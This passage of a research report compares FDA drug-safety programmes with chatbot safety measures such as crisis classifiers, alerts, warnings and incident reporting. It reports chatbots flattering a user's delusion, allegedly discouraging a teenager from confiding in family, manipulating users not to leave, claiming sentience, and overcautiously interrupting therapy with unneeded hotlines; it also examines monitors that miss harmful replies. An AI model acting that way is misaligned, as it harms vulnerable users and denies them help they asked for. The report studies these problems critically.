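Claims can miss tests that a free clinic or the manufacturer paid for, so the true figures were probably somewhat better. However, the researchers also assumed that any hospital stay of two days or more included a liver test, which could have made the figures look too good. Many patients still seem to have received bosentan without the test that was supposed to be required. A signature was enough to release the next supply, as it was for years with fentanyl.

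### Detecting a crisis in a conversation

A company that hosts a chatbot can check every message itself, without relying on anyone's signature or requiring the user to travel, give blood or fill in a form. It usually does this with a classifier, a program that labels a message or a whole conversation, for instance as a possible sign of suicidal thinking. The company then decides what each label should trigger.

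Classifiers can work very well on clear test cases. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) tested ASTRA, a monitor separate from the chatbot, on 100 imaginary therapy conversations written by clinicians. Some included open threats of self-harm, and some only hints, such as calling life pointless. ASTRA flagged every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm and raised no false alarms in that category.

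The test was too small and artificial to show how well ASTRA would work with real users. Its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, and where few users are at risk, even a 1% rate would make most flags wrong. ASTRA was also worse at judging the chatbot than at judging the user. It missed about a quarter of the conversations in which the imaginary AI therapist responded badly to self-harm. This is a serious gap because one reason to monitor a chatbot is that its own replies may do harm.

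Monitors have failed in products already in use. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of chatbots built for mental health. Several of the chatbots, including Therabot, had a classifier to detect crises, but the documented failures included missed suicidal thoughts. Few of the studies systematically tracked harm to users.

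### What companies do after a flag

The mildest response is to change what the user sees. In one chatbot in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, a message about suicide or self-harm switched off the language model, and the user got a prewritten reply with crisis lines. Anthropic said in December 2025 that a classifier on its Claude app brings up a banner with helplines and leaves the conversation open. Simulations provide some evidence that this kind of intervention can help. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 34.4% of conversations between character chatbots and simulated vulnerable users ended with the simulated user in a worse state. Adding a monitor that intervened reduced the share significantly.

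Another option is to switch the conversation to a more careful model, as ChatGPT has done with some sensitive conversations. OpenAI has published measurements of the quality of replies, but they don't show whether people fared better after the switch.

Alerts bring in someone who can act outside the conversation. When ChatGPT detects that a teenager with a linked parent account may be in danger of self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case and can notify the parents. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, some alerts never arrived. Parents may also be the wrong people to alert, for example if a teenager is being abused at home or is hiding their sexuality from a hostile family. Alerting a contact the user picked in advance avoids some of these problems with parents, and OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring that option.

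Human reviewers can also catch a classifier's mistakes. Clare, a mental health app in the review, deliberately flags too many messages and has people sort through them. This is feasible for a small service, but a product with a billion weekly users would have to reserve reviewers for the most alarming conversations. Most of the products that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed had little human oversight of conversations.

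Limits on use, such as Character.AI's brief two-hour cap for teenagers or the hours that parents can set on ChatGPT, don't require detection. There is no evidence on how either company's limit affects mental health. The closest large test is China's 2019 rule limiting under-18s to 90 minutes of online video games on most days. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed about seven billion hours of playing time and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell afterwards, though their data did not separate minors from adults.

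Limiting the length of each conversation may be more useful than limiting total time. In the audit with simulated users, chatbots' replies got worse as conversations went on, and according to the feedback-loop theory, a chatbot builds on whatever the user has already said. Starting a new conversation would remove those earlier messages while letting the person keep talking. This would help less if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations.

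### Less privacy and less honesty

Clozapine's programme collected only a blood count, from people who already had a doctor. A classifier that looks for users in crisis has to scan everyone's conversations, including those about affairs, illnesses and crimes. Automatic scanning is less intrusive than having a stranger read the messages, but a flag can lead to that too, and any record of who seemed suicidal could leak or end up in court. OpenAI has tried to limit the consequences of being flagged, saying in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

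Monitoring can also make people less honest, which would make it less accurate. Good evidence of this comes from the US Army, where Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) compared the routine health screening that soldiers complete after combat with an anonymous survey of soldiers from the same brigade. Soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often on the anonymous survey. Chatbot users who learn that their parents may be told if they mention suicide have a similar reason not to mention it.

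A clozapine patient can skip a blood test but can't easily fake the result, whereas a chatbot user controls everything the classifier sees.

### When refusal makes things worse

A chatbot that suddenly stops a conversation may hurt someone who has just told it something painful. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They describe a post by a user who felt complete empathy from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted, leaving the user distressed and alone. They compare this to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which professional ethics forbid because it can feel like abandonment.

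They propose a slower exit, called the "Compassionate Completion Standard". The chatbot explains its limits before any crisis. If the conversation triggers a safety rule, the chatbot acknowledges the person's feelings, explains the rule in plain words and says that the limit is not the user's fault. It then offers at least two next steps, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline, and helps with the one the user picks.

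Ni and Yang present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence that abrupt refusals cause lasting harm is mostly individual accounts and analogy. One of their sample lines invites the user to come back and keep building on what works, which could deepen dependence on the chatbot. But the basic advice is easy to follow, and a company could test it by randomly assigning flagged users to a slow exit or a standard message and asking both groups the next day how they are.

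In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations, but instructed them not to use it when a user might be about to harm themselves or someone else.

### Safety habits that interrupt therapy

Some well-established treatments require patients to endure distress. In prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress, the patient retells a terrible memory in detail and learns that the fear is bearable. A therapist who interrupts to comfort the patient can undo the effect, because the patient learns to escape the memory again.

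Suhas and colleagues gave four models 250 moments from simulated sessions of this therapy. All four replied warmly, but three often interrupted patients to tell them to notice the room around them or breathe slowly. These three also added crisis hotlines to ordinary exercises. When one simulated patient was recalling a hostage situation, a small Gemini model told the patient to follow the authorities' instructions at the scene. The researchers blame safety training, which rewards replies that sound protective.

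That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it did not compare the same model with and without safety training. AI judges scored the replies and often disagreed about whether a reply was therapeutically appropriate. The most dramatic result, a collapse in quality when there was an imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, comes from only six scenarios. In those, it may have been right to drop the therapy exercise and deal with the danger.

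The models also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly inserted crisis resources in 2 flagged cases, compared with 139 for the Gemini model, so companies can probably train models to do this much less often. Another remedy, suggested by Szoke and colleagues, is to have a separate monitor check for danger so that the chatbot doesn't have to react to every dark remark. Someone who says they feel hopeless could then explore why with the chatbot while the monitor checks for signs of a plan.

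### Should access depend on the result?

Access to a general-purpose chatbot should not depend on what monitoring finds. When a clozapine patient's white cell count falls, the drug is the likely cause, and stopping it usually lets the count recover. But a chatbot may have had nothing to do with why a user is writing about suicide, and taking it away does not treat the distress. The user can also open a different chatbot within a minute and will know what not to say next time. Even for clozapine, which has an accurate test and an effective response to a bad result, the FDA concluded that making supply depend on documented tests was no longer worth the burden.

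Signs of psychosis or mania are a harder case, because the conversation itself may be making the illness worse. Here a company could reasonably withdraw particular features while leaving the chatbot available. It could stop romantic roleplay, turn off memory of earlier conversations, refuse to develop a grandiose theory further, or end long overnight sessions. The person could still talk to the chatbot, and it could steer them towards help.

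Full suspension makes sense only where someone has agreed to take over. A clinic that prescribes a therapy chatbot could pause it after a worrying result if a clinician called the patient the same day. A person with bipolar disorder could also arrange, while well, for an app to lock at night if their messages suggest mania and to tell a friend they have named.

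## Warnings, patient agreements and reminders

When FDA ended clozapine's programme, it kept the warning on the drug's label and added a leaflet for patients. Information is the least restrictive control a regulator has, because it leaves the decision to the doctor and the patient. It is also the easiest to adapt for a chatbot. But a warning reduces harm only if people notice it, learn something new, act on it and end up safer. Many evaluations measure only what people know, which can be misleading. Nine in ten fentanyl prescribers knew the main rule, yet many patients who should not have had the drug still got it.

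### Boxes, leaflets and signatures

A boxed warning is a short statement inside a black border at the top of a drug's prescribing information. Contemporary Pediatrics' *After drug warning, teen suicide attempts jump* describes it as the strongest kind of warning. Its main readers are doctors. A medication guide is for patients, and pharmacists hand it out with certain riskier drugs. By signing a patient agreement, patients confirm that they have read about the risks and accept the precautions.

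Requiring a signature makes a patient agreement a stricter control than a medication guide. A patient can throw the guide away unread and still take the drug, but where a REMS requires an agreement, a patient who won't sign can't get the drug. iPLEDGE adds a monthly quiz. An agreement therefore needs to achieve something that the guide and the doctor's explanation don't.

### The mifepristone form trial

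Mifepristone ends an early pregnancy when taken with a second drug, misoprostol, and doctors also use it to treat miscarriage. Its restricted-access programme requires certified prescribers, certified pharmacies and a signed patient agreement. In 2016 the manufacturer, Danco, asked FDA to drop the agreement, and the agency's reviewers found that it duplicated the medication guide and ordinary counselling. *FDA preemption of conflicting state drug regulation* recounts that the commissioner overruled the reviewers on the grounds that the form would not interfere with access and would give more assurance that patients understood the risks.

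The trial examined the second of those grounds. According to the registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2026), the trial enrolled 637 patients aged 15 or over at five sites in California, Colorado, Illinois, Kansas and Minnesota between January and October 2025. All patients first received standard counselling and the medication guide. They were then randomly assigned to answer 12 questions either before or after reading and signing the form. The questions covered when to seek medical care, how well the drugs work, how to take them, and their risks and side effects.

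RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection in FDA’s REMS* reports a trial, published in JAMA Internal Medicine, in which people given the patient agreement form knew the same amount as people who were not. With about 320 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, so any benefit it missed was probably small. The scoring also gave the form an advantage, because it counted an answer as correct if it matched what the form said.

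However, the trial tested the form as an addition to counselling. If patients already knew most of the answers after counselling, the form could add little to their knowledge. A mandatory form might matter more where counselling is rushed or poor. The researchers tested knowledge only once, during the same visit, so the trial can't show whether patients who had signed were quicker to seek help for heavy bleeding a week later. They also registered the trial seven months after it ended, so readers can't use the registry to check what they had planned in advance.

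Mifepristone's restrictions are politically contested. Three American medical societies, ACOG, SMFM and SFP, asked FDA to remove the whole programme, including the form, in their *Citizen Petition* (2025). Opponents of abortion want tighter rules. According to Halpern's *Overton FDA Nomination Withdrawn* (2026), FDA is reviewing the drug's safety at President Trump's request and has promised findings by March 2027, and the review could bring back a requirement to prescribe it in person. The trial provides evidence about the form but little about the rest of the dispute.

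Giving patients better information may help more than asking them for another signature. *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone* (Krishnamurti, White and colleagues, 2025) tested a one-page sheet that FDA had proposed for all prescriptions. The proposed rules did not require the sheet to say how large a drug's risks were or to describe its benefits. A version with those numbers informed people better and left them feeling better equipped to decide, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Updated Drug Information Handout Outdoes FDA's Version*. Merely shortening a document seems to do less. In *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, which involved volunteers for a medical study, the median comprehension score was 13 out of 16 with either form.

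### What followed the antidepressant warnings

Warnings can also change behaviour in unintended ways. In 2003 and 2004 FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. In October 2004 it ordered a boxed warning, which it extended to young adults in 2007. In trials, young people on antidepressants had shown such thoughts or behaviour about twice as often as those on placebo, although most of these events were thoughts, not attempts. FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients on the drugs more closely.

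Lu, Zhang and colleagues (*Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, 2014) used records from 11 American health plans to compare what happened after the warnings with what would be expected from earlier trends. Because insurance records often miss suicide attempts, they counted poisonings by psychiatric drugs instead. The changes below are for the second year after the warnings.

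| Age group | Antidepressant use | Poisonings | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | down 31.0% | up 21.7% | no change |
| 18–29 | down 24.3% | up 33.7% | no change |
| 30–64 | down 14.5% | up 5.2% (compatible with chance) | no change |

The increases in poisonings look large as percentages but come to about 77 extra cases among 2.5 million young people. The fall in prescriptions is more striking, especially among adults over 30, a group FDA had not warned about. Lu and colleagues partly blame the news coverage, which relied heavily on frightening anecdotes.

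Whether the warnings led to deaths is still disputed. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), a systematic review, selected the 11 best-designed studies out of 34. Stephen Soumerai, who had also worked on the 2014 study, led the review. Only one of the 11 studies had measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and it found no evidence that they did. Several found a drop in mental health care, with visits for depression down 20% to 40%, according to The Hospitalist. The review reports that poisonings and suicides then rose.

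Plöderl and Hengartner (2021), in *Effect of the FDA Black Box Suicidality Warnings for Antidepressants*, looked for changes in the trend of American suicide rates from 1981 to 2019 and found none that coincided with the warnings. The decline in suicides reversed in about 2007 among adolescents, when prescriptions were already rising again, and in about 2001 among young adults, before any warning. They also consider poisonings a poor stand-in for suicide attempts. Their analysis can't exclude a small effect in either direction, but it makes it implausible that the warnings caused a large rise in deaths.

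Defenders of the antidepressant warning see some of the changes that followed as a success. *Duty to Warn*, by Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), argues that doctors became more careful and treated young people with psychotherapy more often, and that prescribing returned to its earlier level within five years. Dutch and British figures in *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* also show temporary changes, while use of the main type of antidepressant doubled over the decade.

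The evidence that prescribing fell is much stronger than the evidence that monitoring improved or that lives were lost. The fall shows that a warning can deprive people of some of a product's benefit even though it forbids nothing. In terms of the earlier rule, a warning can lower *k* without changing *r* much. Britain's medicines regulator is now trying to warn patients without that effect. In October 2026, it announced a boxed warning for antidepressant leaflets and a card for patients, and said that the aim was "not to discourage use" (MHRA, 2026).

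### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

The most common chatbot warning is a notice that the user is talking to a machine, and some American laws require companion chatbots to repeat it every few hours. Such a notice can strongly affect people who thought they were talking to a human. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from people or from a chatbot. When the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%.

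But people who open ChatGPT or a companion app generally know they are talking to an AI, and knowing this doesn't necessarily make them less open to influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Most participants believed the label, but the arguments were about as persuasive with it as without it.

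Users can also remain attached to a chatbot despite a notice that it isn't real. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot. The New York Times reported that the app displayed a notice above the chats that everything the characters said was made up, and that the boy knew his companion was not a real person.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026), in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, argue that repeated notices that a chatbot isn't human may even do harm. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, so the notice may encourage the intimacy it was supposed to limit. For someone with no other confidant, it may also be a painful reminder of being alone. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect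 support. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people found the same kind of AI-written reply more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written it. A notice can therefore take away some comfort, though the participants weren't selected for being isolated, and a momentary loss of comfort isn't the same as harm.

Nobody in those studies received repeated reminders over weeks of companionship, so the harm from reminders remains a hypothesis. Some users do lose track of what they are talking to, and chatbots had often presented themselves as sentient in the chat logs of people in delusional spirals. Correcting the belief that a chatbot is sentient seems worth some discomfort. People are also entitled to know what they are talking to, whether or not knowing improves their health.

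These replies justify a clear notice at the start and a truthful answer whenever a user asks or seems confused. They give much weaker support for notices on a timer, which might appear just as someone describes a bereavement. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves call for research on when to give reminders and when to hold them back. A company could do this research by varying the timing at random.

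### Breaks, helplines and medical disclaimers

OpenAI added prompts to take a break to ChatGPT in August 2025. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) reports a large test of a similar prompt in online gambling, a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games. Players stopped in 0.67% of the sessions in which a simple version appeared. They stopped in 1.39% when the message also told them how unusual such long sessions were and mentioned common mistaken beliefs about winning. The added information roughly doubled the rate of stopping, but players still continued in more than 98% of sessions.

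A companion chatbot may work against warnings and reminders by pressing users to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes to popular companion apps and found that more than a third drew a manipulative reply, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. Fixing those replies would probably help more than adding a pop-up.

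Helpline messages at least direct users to someone who can help. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) tested them in a randomised trial on Koko, a peer-support app, among users whose posts had been flagged by software as signs of a crisis. Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the services the app suggested, and one of the most common reasons for reluctance was that they "just want to chat". The app also asked some users what was putting them off and responded to their answers. Among users who replied to a follow-up several hours later, those who got this short exchange used crisis services 23% more than those who didn't. Fewer than half replied, so the true effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that a chatbot should ask what is keeping a user from seeking help instead of repeating the helpline number.

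Repeating a warning can fail completely. In response to the lawsuit over the 16-year-old's suicide, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His family says that ChatGPT also discouraged him from confiding in them. Nobody can know what would have happened without the messages, but after the first dozen had led to nothing, there was little reason to expect later ones to work.

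Disclaimers have mostly disappeared from language models' answers to medical questions. In *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to under 1% for 2025 models. This may matter less than it seems, because readers soon learn to skip a sentence that appears under every answer.

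Expressing doubt about a particular answer is more useful. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave medical questions to 404 people, some of whom also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a phrase like the one in the title, people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. Such warnings work only if the system expresses doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

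### Who can act on a message

The people in that experiment were calm, had an incentive to be right and could choose another answer. Information works best in conditions like those, where the user controls the risk and can act on what they learn. For example, a natalizumab patient who knows the early symptoms of the brain infection can call a doctor, and a ChatGPT user who learns that the model is unsure about a drug interaction can ask a pharmacist.

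Someone in a suicidal crisis may understand a helpline message and still lack the energy or hope to call. A delusion can change how someone interprets the message. For example, a person who believes they have discovered something that powerful people want to suppress could easily read a safety notice as part of the suppression. Mania tends to make people feel unusually well, so they may think a suggestion to rest doesn't apply to them.

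A company can tell some of these people, while they are well, that talking to a chatbot through several nights can be a warning sign of mania. Families can use the same information, and may still be able to act on it when the user can't.

People sometimes take in information that contradicts a delusion while they are still in it. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that the man who believed he had invented a groundbreaking formula asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him. Throughout those three weeks, his screen showed a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. His belief began to collapse when he described his discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real close to zero.

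## Counting harm after release and judging whether a programme works

A company that adds a warning, an age check or a crisis monitor needs to find out whether fewer people then come to harm. Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades and still can't give a clear answer for most restricted programmes.

### Reports, registries and insurance claims

The oldest source of evidence is the spontaneous report, in which someone tells the regulator that a patient fell ill after taking a drug. American manufacturers must report serious, unexpected events within 15 days, according to *Discrepancies in regulations in post-marketing safety surveillance of drug-device combination products*. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that, in the median study, 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. Regulators also can't calculate how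 often a drug causes harm from these reports alone, because the reports don't count the people who took it and stayed well.

Such reports work best when the harm is rare and distinctive, as the brain infection PML was. Analysts can partly make up for the missing denominator by comparing drugs. Suppose 3% of reports about one drug mention liver failure, against 0.3% of reports about other drugs. The ratio of 10 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely, since a single news story can prompt many reports.

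A registry counts the people treated with a drug, which makes it possible to calculate how often patients are harmed. Natalizumab's registry did this for PML, a rare brain infection. But when every patient is in the programme, the registry has no comparison group, and it can lose track of people who stop treatment.

Insurance claims cover patients whether or not they take part in a programme. Researchers used these claims to check whether patients taking bosentan had their liver tests, and to compare pregnancies among patients taking isotretinoin with pregnancies among those taking other acne drugs.

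| Source | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous reports | That a new or very unusual harm exists | Most cases, and how many people took the drug |
| Registry | How often harm occurs, and in which users | What would have happened without the programme |
| Insurance claims | Whether patients had required tests, and how they compare with people on other drugs | Anything that nobody billed for |

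### The Inspector General's verdict

In 2013 the US health department's internal watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, examined how well FDA knew its own REMS programmes. It used its main conclusion as the report's title, *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety*. FDA had approved 199 REMS by the end of 2011. The inspectors could compare the manufacturer's latest assessment with FDA's review for 49 of them.

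| Strictest part of the programme | Met all goals | Did not | FDA could not tell | FDA did not say | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-use elements | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Letters and other messages to doctors | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| Patient leaflet | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 49 |

The strictest programmes have the worst record here, but they also tend to have more and harder goals, and missing a single goal counts as failure. Their record therefore doesn't show that they work less well than leaflets. Most of the failures concerned knowledge. Patients knew too little about the risks in 14 of the 21 failing programmes, and prescribers knew too little in 12. Whether a programme meets its knowledge goals doesn't show whether it prevents injuries.

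FDA often couldn't tell whether a programme worked because the manufacturers hadn't supplied the data. Of the 49 assessments, 23 lacked information that FDA had asked for, and FDA had no power to punish the omission. It could act against companies that sent their assessments in late, as ten did, but it had never done so. FDA's earlier reviews had identified 22 problems, and 19 of them remained at the next assessment.

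By law, FDA must also evaluate the safe-use elements of at least one drug a year. In nearly four years it had done this once, for isotretinoin, and it lacked data from before the restrictions. The inspectors recommended that FDA consider withdrawing a drug from the market if its programme keeps failing after several changes. This recommendation follows from the legal test for safe-use elements.

FDA accepted most of the recommendations but said that measuring the effect of a REMS would always be difficult.

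### What later reviews found

In 2020 the HHS Office of Inspector General returned to the subject with a study of two opioid programmes, one for fast-acting fentanyl and one for long-acting opioids. The main goal of the long-acting opioid programme was to reduce overdoses and other serious harm from misuse, but the data were too poor for FDA to tell whether it had. Several other campaigns against opioid misuse were running at the same time, so even a clear fall in overdoses would have been hard to attribute to the programme. In 2018 FDA changed the programme's goals and began measuring how many prescribers took voluntary training. That number is much easier to count, but it could rise even while overdoses were rising.

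*Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2023) summarises research on individual programmes, which gives mixed results. Unapproved use of eltrombopag, a drug that raises platelet counts, fell while its programme was running. A programme for two anaemia drugs had no detectable effect on how often doctors started patients on them without good evidence. Only 28% of prescribers had taken the long-acting opioid training by 2016, yet one study found fewer overdoses among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Its researchers acknowledged they couldn't separate the programme's effect from everything else being done about opioids.

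### Counting forms instead of injuries

Most assessments concentrate on whether people carry out the programme's steps (process measures) rather than whether patients come to harm (outcome measures). Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato (2020), in *Adaptation for Regulatory Application*, classified 537 measures from the assessment plans of 18 programmes approved between 2014 and 2018. About 70% concerned implementation, such as the date the website went live or the number of prescriptions from uncertified doctors. Only about 5% concerned health outcomes, and 1.5% concerned whether the safety practices lasted.

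Forms are easier to count than injuries, because a programme's database records forms automatically, whereas a rare injury may happen months later and be treated in a hospital where staff have never heard of the programme. Process measures are also informative when the step being measured clearly leads to the outcome. A missed blood test in the first weeks on clozapine matters because the test can catch a falling white cell count in time. Passing a quiz about fentanyl mattered much less, because doctors who knew the rule often broke it.

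One doctor interviewed by Sarpatwari and colleagues pointed out that natalizumab's programme recorded that monitoring had taken place, but not whether anyone had done it properly.

FDA now asks companies to plan how they will measure a programme while they design it. Its draft "logic model", which Toyserkani and colleagues describe, sets out how each activity should lead to a health outcome, and the assumptions behind this. For a chatbot's crisis monitor, the steps might be that the classifier detects a suicidal user, the chatbot suggests help, the user contacts someone and the crisis passes. A company that counts only the suggestions doesn't measure whether the classifier detects suicidal users, whether they contact anyone or whether the crisis passes.

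### What the programmes cost patients and doctors

Patients and caregivers in the earlier interviews by Sarpatwari and colleagues had other complaints besides the trouble many patients had getting their drugs. Of the 63 people interviewed, 15 (24%) called the requirements excessive, and 20 (32%) thought the programme existed to benefit the manufacturer or the doctor, for example by protecting them from lawsuits. A patient with a lung disease disliked having to share personal data with so many people but couldn't refuse without losing the medicine.

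Patients may also understand less than they think. Chimonas, Cosenza and colleagues (2025), in *Prescription Drugs Subject to a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, interviewed 49 patients and caregivers, and 47 of them felt well informed. Yet some didn't know about the risks that had led to the programme, or why it required its precautions. Three-quarters of those interviewed had been to college, so patients in general may well understand less. A chatbot company that asks users whether its safety information was clear could likewise hear yes from people who don't know the chatbot's main risks.

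Most of the 31 doctors in the 2023 study thought the programmes had little effect on their practice, because they would have taken the same precautions anyway. Several thought the programmes would be more useful to doctors who rarely treat the disease. But 28 of the 31 worked at academic medical centres, so the sample consisted mostly of doctors who needed the programmes least.

Doctors can also support a rule that they think burdens patients. In *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*, most prescribers supported the clozapine programme, although 71% said the blood tests were a burden for patients.

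The burdens of restricted access may push patients towards other drugs. DeMartino's *Impact of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies in Oncology* reports a 2010 survey in which 60% of the cancer clinicians and pharmacists who responded expected REMS to have this effect, though the survey didn't measure whether patients switched. If they did, an assessment that follows only the restricted drug would count the switch as harm avoided, even if the other drug was worse.

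### How manufacturers used restrictions to delay generics

Restricted distribution also gave manufacturers a way to hold off competitors. A company that wants to sell a generic drug must show that its version behaves like the original in the body, so it needs samples, which it normally buys from a wholesaler. If only certified pharmacies can supply the original, the company may have to ask the manufacturer for samples, and some manufacturers refused, citing safety. Celgene, which sold thalidomide, faced antitrust suits over such refusals. By 2018, FDA had received more than 150 inquiries from generic companies struggling to get samples of various drugs.

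The law already barred manufacturers from using safe-use elements to block or delay a generic. But generic companies had no quick way to enforce this until Congress passed the CREATES Act in December 2019. The act lets a generic company sue for samples. It also lets FDA accept a separate safety programme for the generic, so a brand company can no longer delay a generic by dragging out talks about a shared programme.

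Jazz Pharmaceuticals patented the computer system that controlled distribution of its narcolepsy drug, sodium oxybate, and added the patent to FDA's official list, where it could delay competitors. In 2023 a federal appeals court ordered the company to remove the patent from the list. A large chatbot company that owned the only approved age check or crisis monitor could similarly use it to delay smaller rivals.

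### How programmes end

A programme can outlast the reasons for it. Anyone may petition FDA to change one, but Krupka (2024) reports in *Exasperated But Not Exhausted* that petitioners regularly wait years for an answer. FDA may end a programme because the drug has turned out to be safer than feared or because doctors have learned to manage the danger without supervision, and in 2025 it ended programmes for each of these reasons.

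Endothelin receptor antagonists, such as bosentan, caused birth defects in animals, so FDA imposed pregnancy-related requirements. FDA's *Endothelin Receptor Antagonist REMS Information* reports that two decades of reports on women who took the drugs while pregnant did not show the pattern of defects seen in animals. In April 2025 the agency therefore ended the programmes for ambrisentan, macitentan and aprocitentan. That autumn it removed the pregnancy requirements for bosentan and sparsentan but kept the liver-damage requirements. PharmaNow's report of the change is dated May 2026, but FDA's own account puts the change in 2025. Pregnant patients must still not take these drugs, according to the label.

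The main weakness in the evidence is the number of pregnancies, which FDA's announcement doesn't give. About 3% of babies have a birth defect. If a drug caused defects in a quarter of exposed pregnancies, a few dozen such pregnancies would be enough to reveal it. Detecting a doubling from 3% to 6% would take roughly 300, and a successful programme keeps the number of exposed pregnancies low. So the data may well rule out a risk as large as thalidomide's, but not a moderate one. Dropping the requirements can still be reasonable, since monthly tests and paperwork are a heavy burden for a risk that may not exist, but it relies on doctors following the label.

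In June 2025 FDA ended the programmes for six CAR-T therapies, which treat blood cancers with the patient's own engineered immune cells. The therapies can set off a dangerous immune reaction and damage the nervous system. According to AABB's *FDA Eliminates REMS for Approved CAR T-Cell Therapies* (2025), FDA reasoned that cancer specialists now have the experience and guidelines to manage these effects, and that ending the programmes would reduce the burden on hospitals and improve access. Hospitals no longer have to be certified or keep tocilizumab, which treats the immune reaction, on site for immediate use. Manufacturers must still follow patients for 15 years, partly to look for new cancers.

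One objection is that the experience FDA cites comes from hospitals that already offer CAR-T. If access improves, more patients will get it at hospitals that are new to it, where the interviewed doctors thought a REMS would be most useful. FDA could have kept certification for, say, a hospital's first 20 patients and then dropped it. Keeping the 15-year studies was sensible, because they can detect harms that take years to appear without making anyone wait for treatment.

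Neither announcement cites evidence that the programme prevented harm. FDA had learned more about the drugs and the doctors, but little about whether its restrictions worked.

### Incident databases and reporting duties for chatbots

Chatbots have nothing like the FDA's reporting system. The nearest equivalents are public databases such as the AI Incident Database, which collect mostly news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that these databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English.

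They searched that database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Two entries matched in 2024 and 12 in 2025. But the estimated number of instances of harm rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, mainly because the later entries included OpenAI's statement about users with suicidal thoughts and a survey of harmful chatbot characters. A second database, run by the OECD, had 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one person remained for 2024 and four for 2025. Depending on the method, counts for 2025 from this kind of source can therefore range from four people to about 110,000 instances of harm.

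Legal duties to report won't fill the gap soon. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but nobody has to publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a few large developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, so a single user's suicide probably wouldn't have to be reported under either state's law.

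*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) proposes a public register where clinicians, users and families could report harm from chatbots, as they can for drugs. The register would be cheap and would probably bring in cases the press never covers. It would also share two faults of drug reporting: it would not show how many people used the product without harm, and reports would surge after every lawsuit. Reports would be more useful if they recorded the product, the date and, with permission, the conversation. They would also need to identify the model, since the name "ChatGPT" alone could refer to any of several.

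### Turning reports into rates

Mengesha and colleagues also try to supply a denominator. They define a precise question, estimate the amount of harm and the amount of use separately, and then compare how fast each is growing. If use is rising but harm per use is falling, they call the trend "mitigating". If both are rising, it is "escalating". For chatbots and self-harm in the United States, the estimate works like this:

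1. Weekly users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. In any week, 0.15% of them have a conversation with signs of suicidal planning, the share that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT. That makes about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
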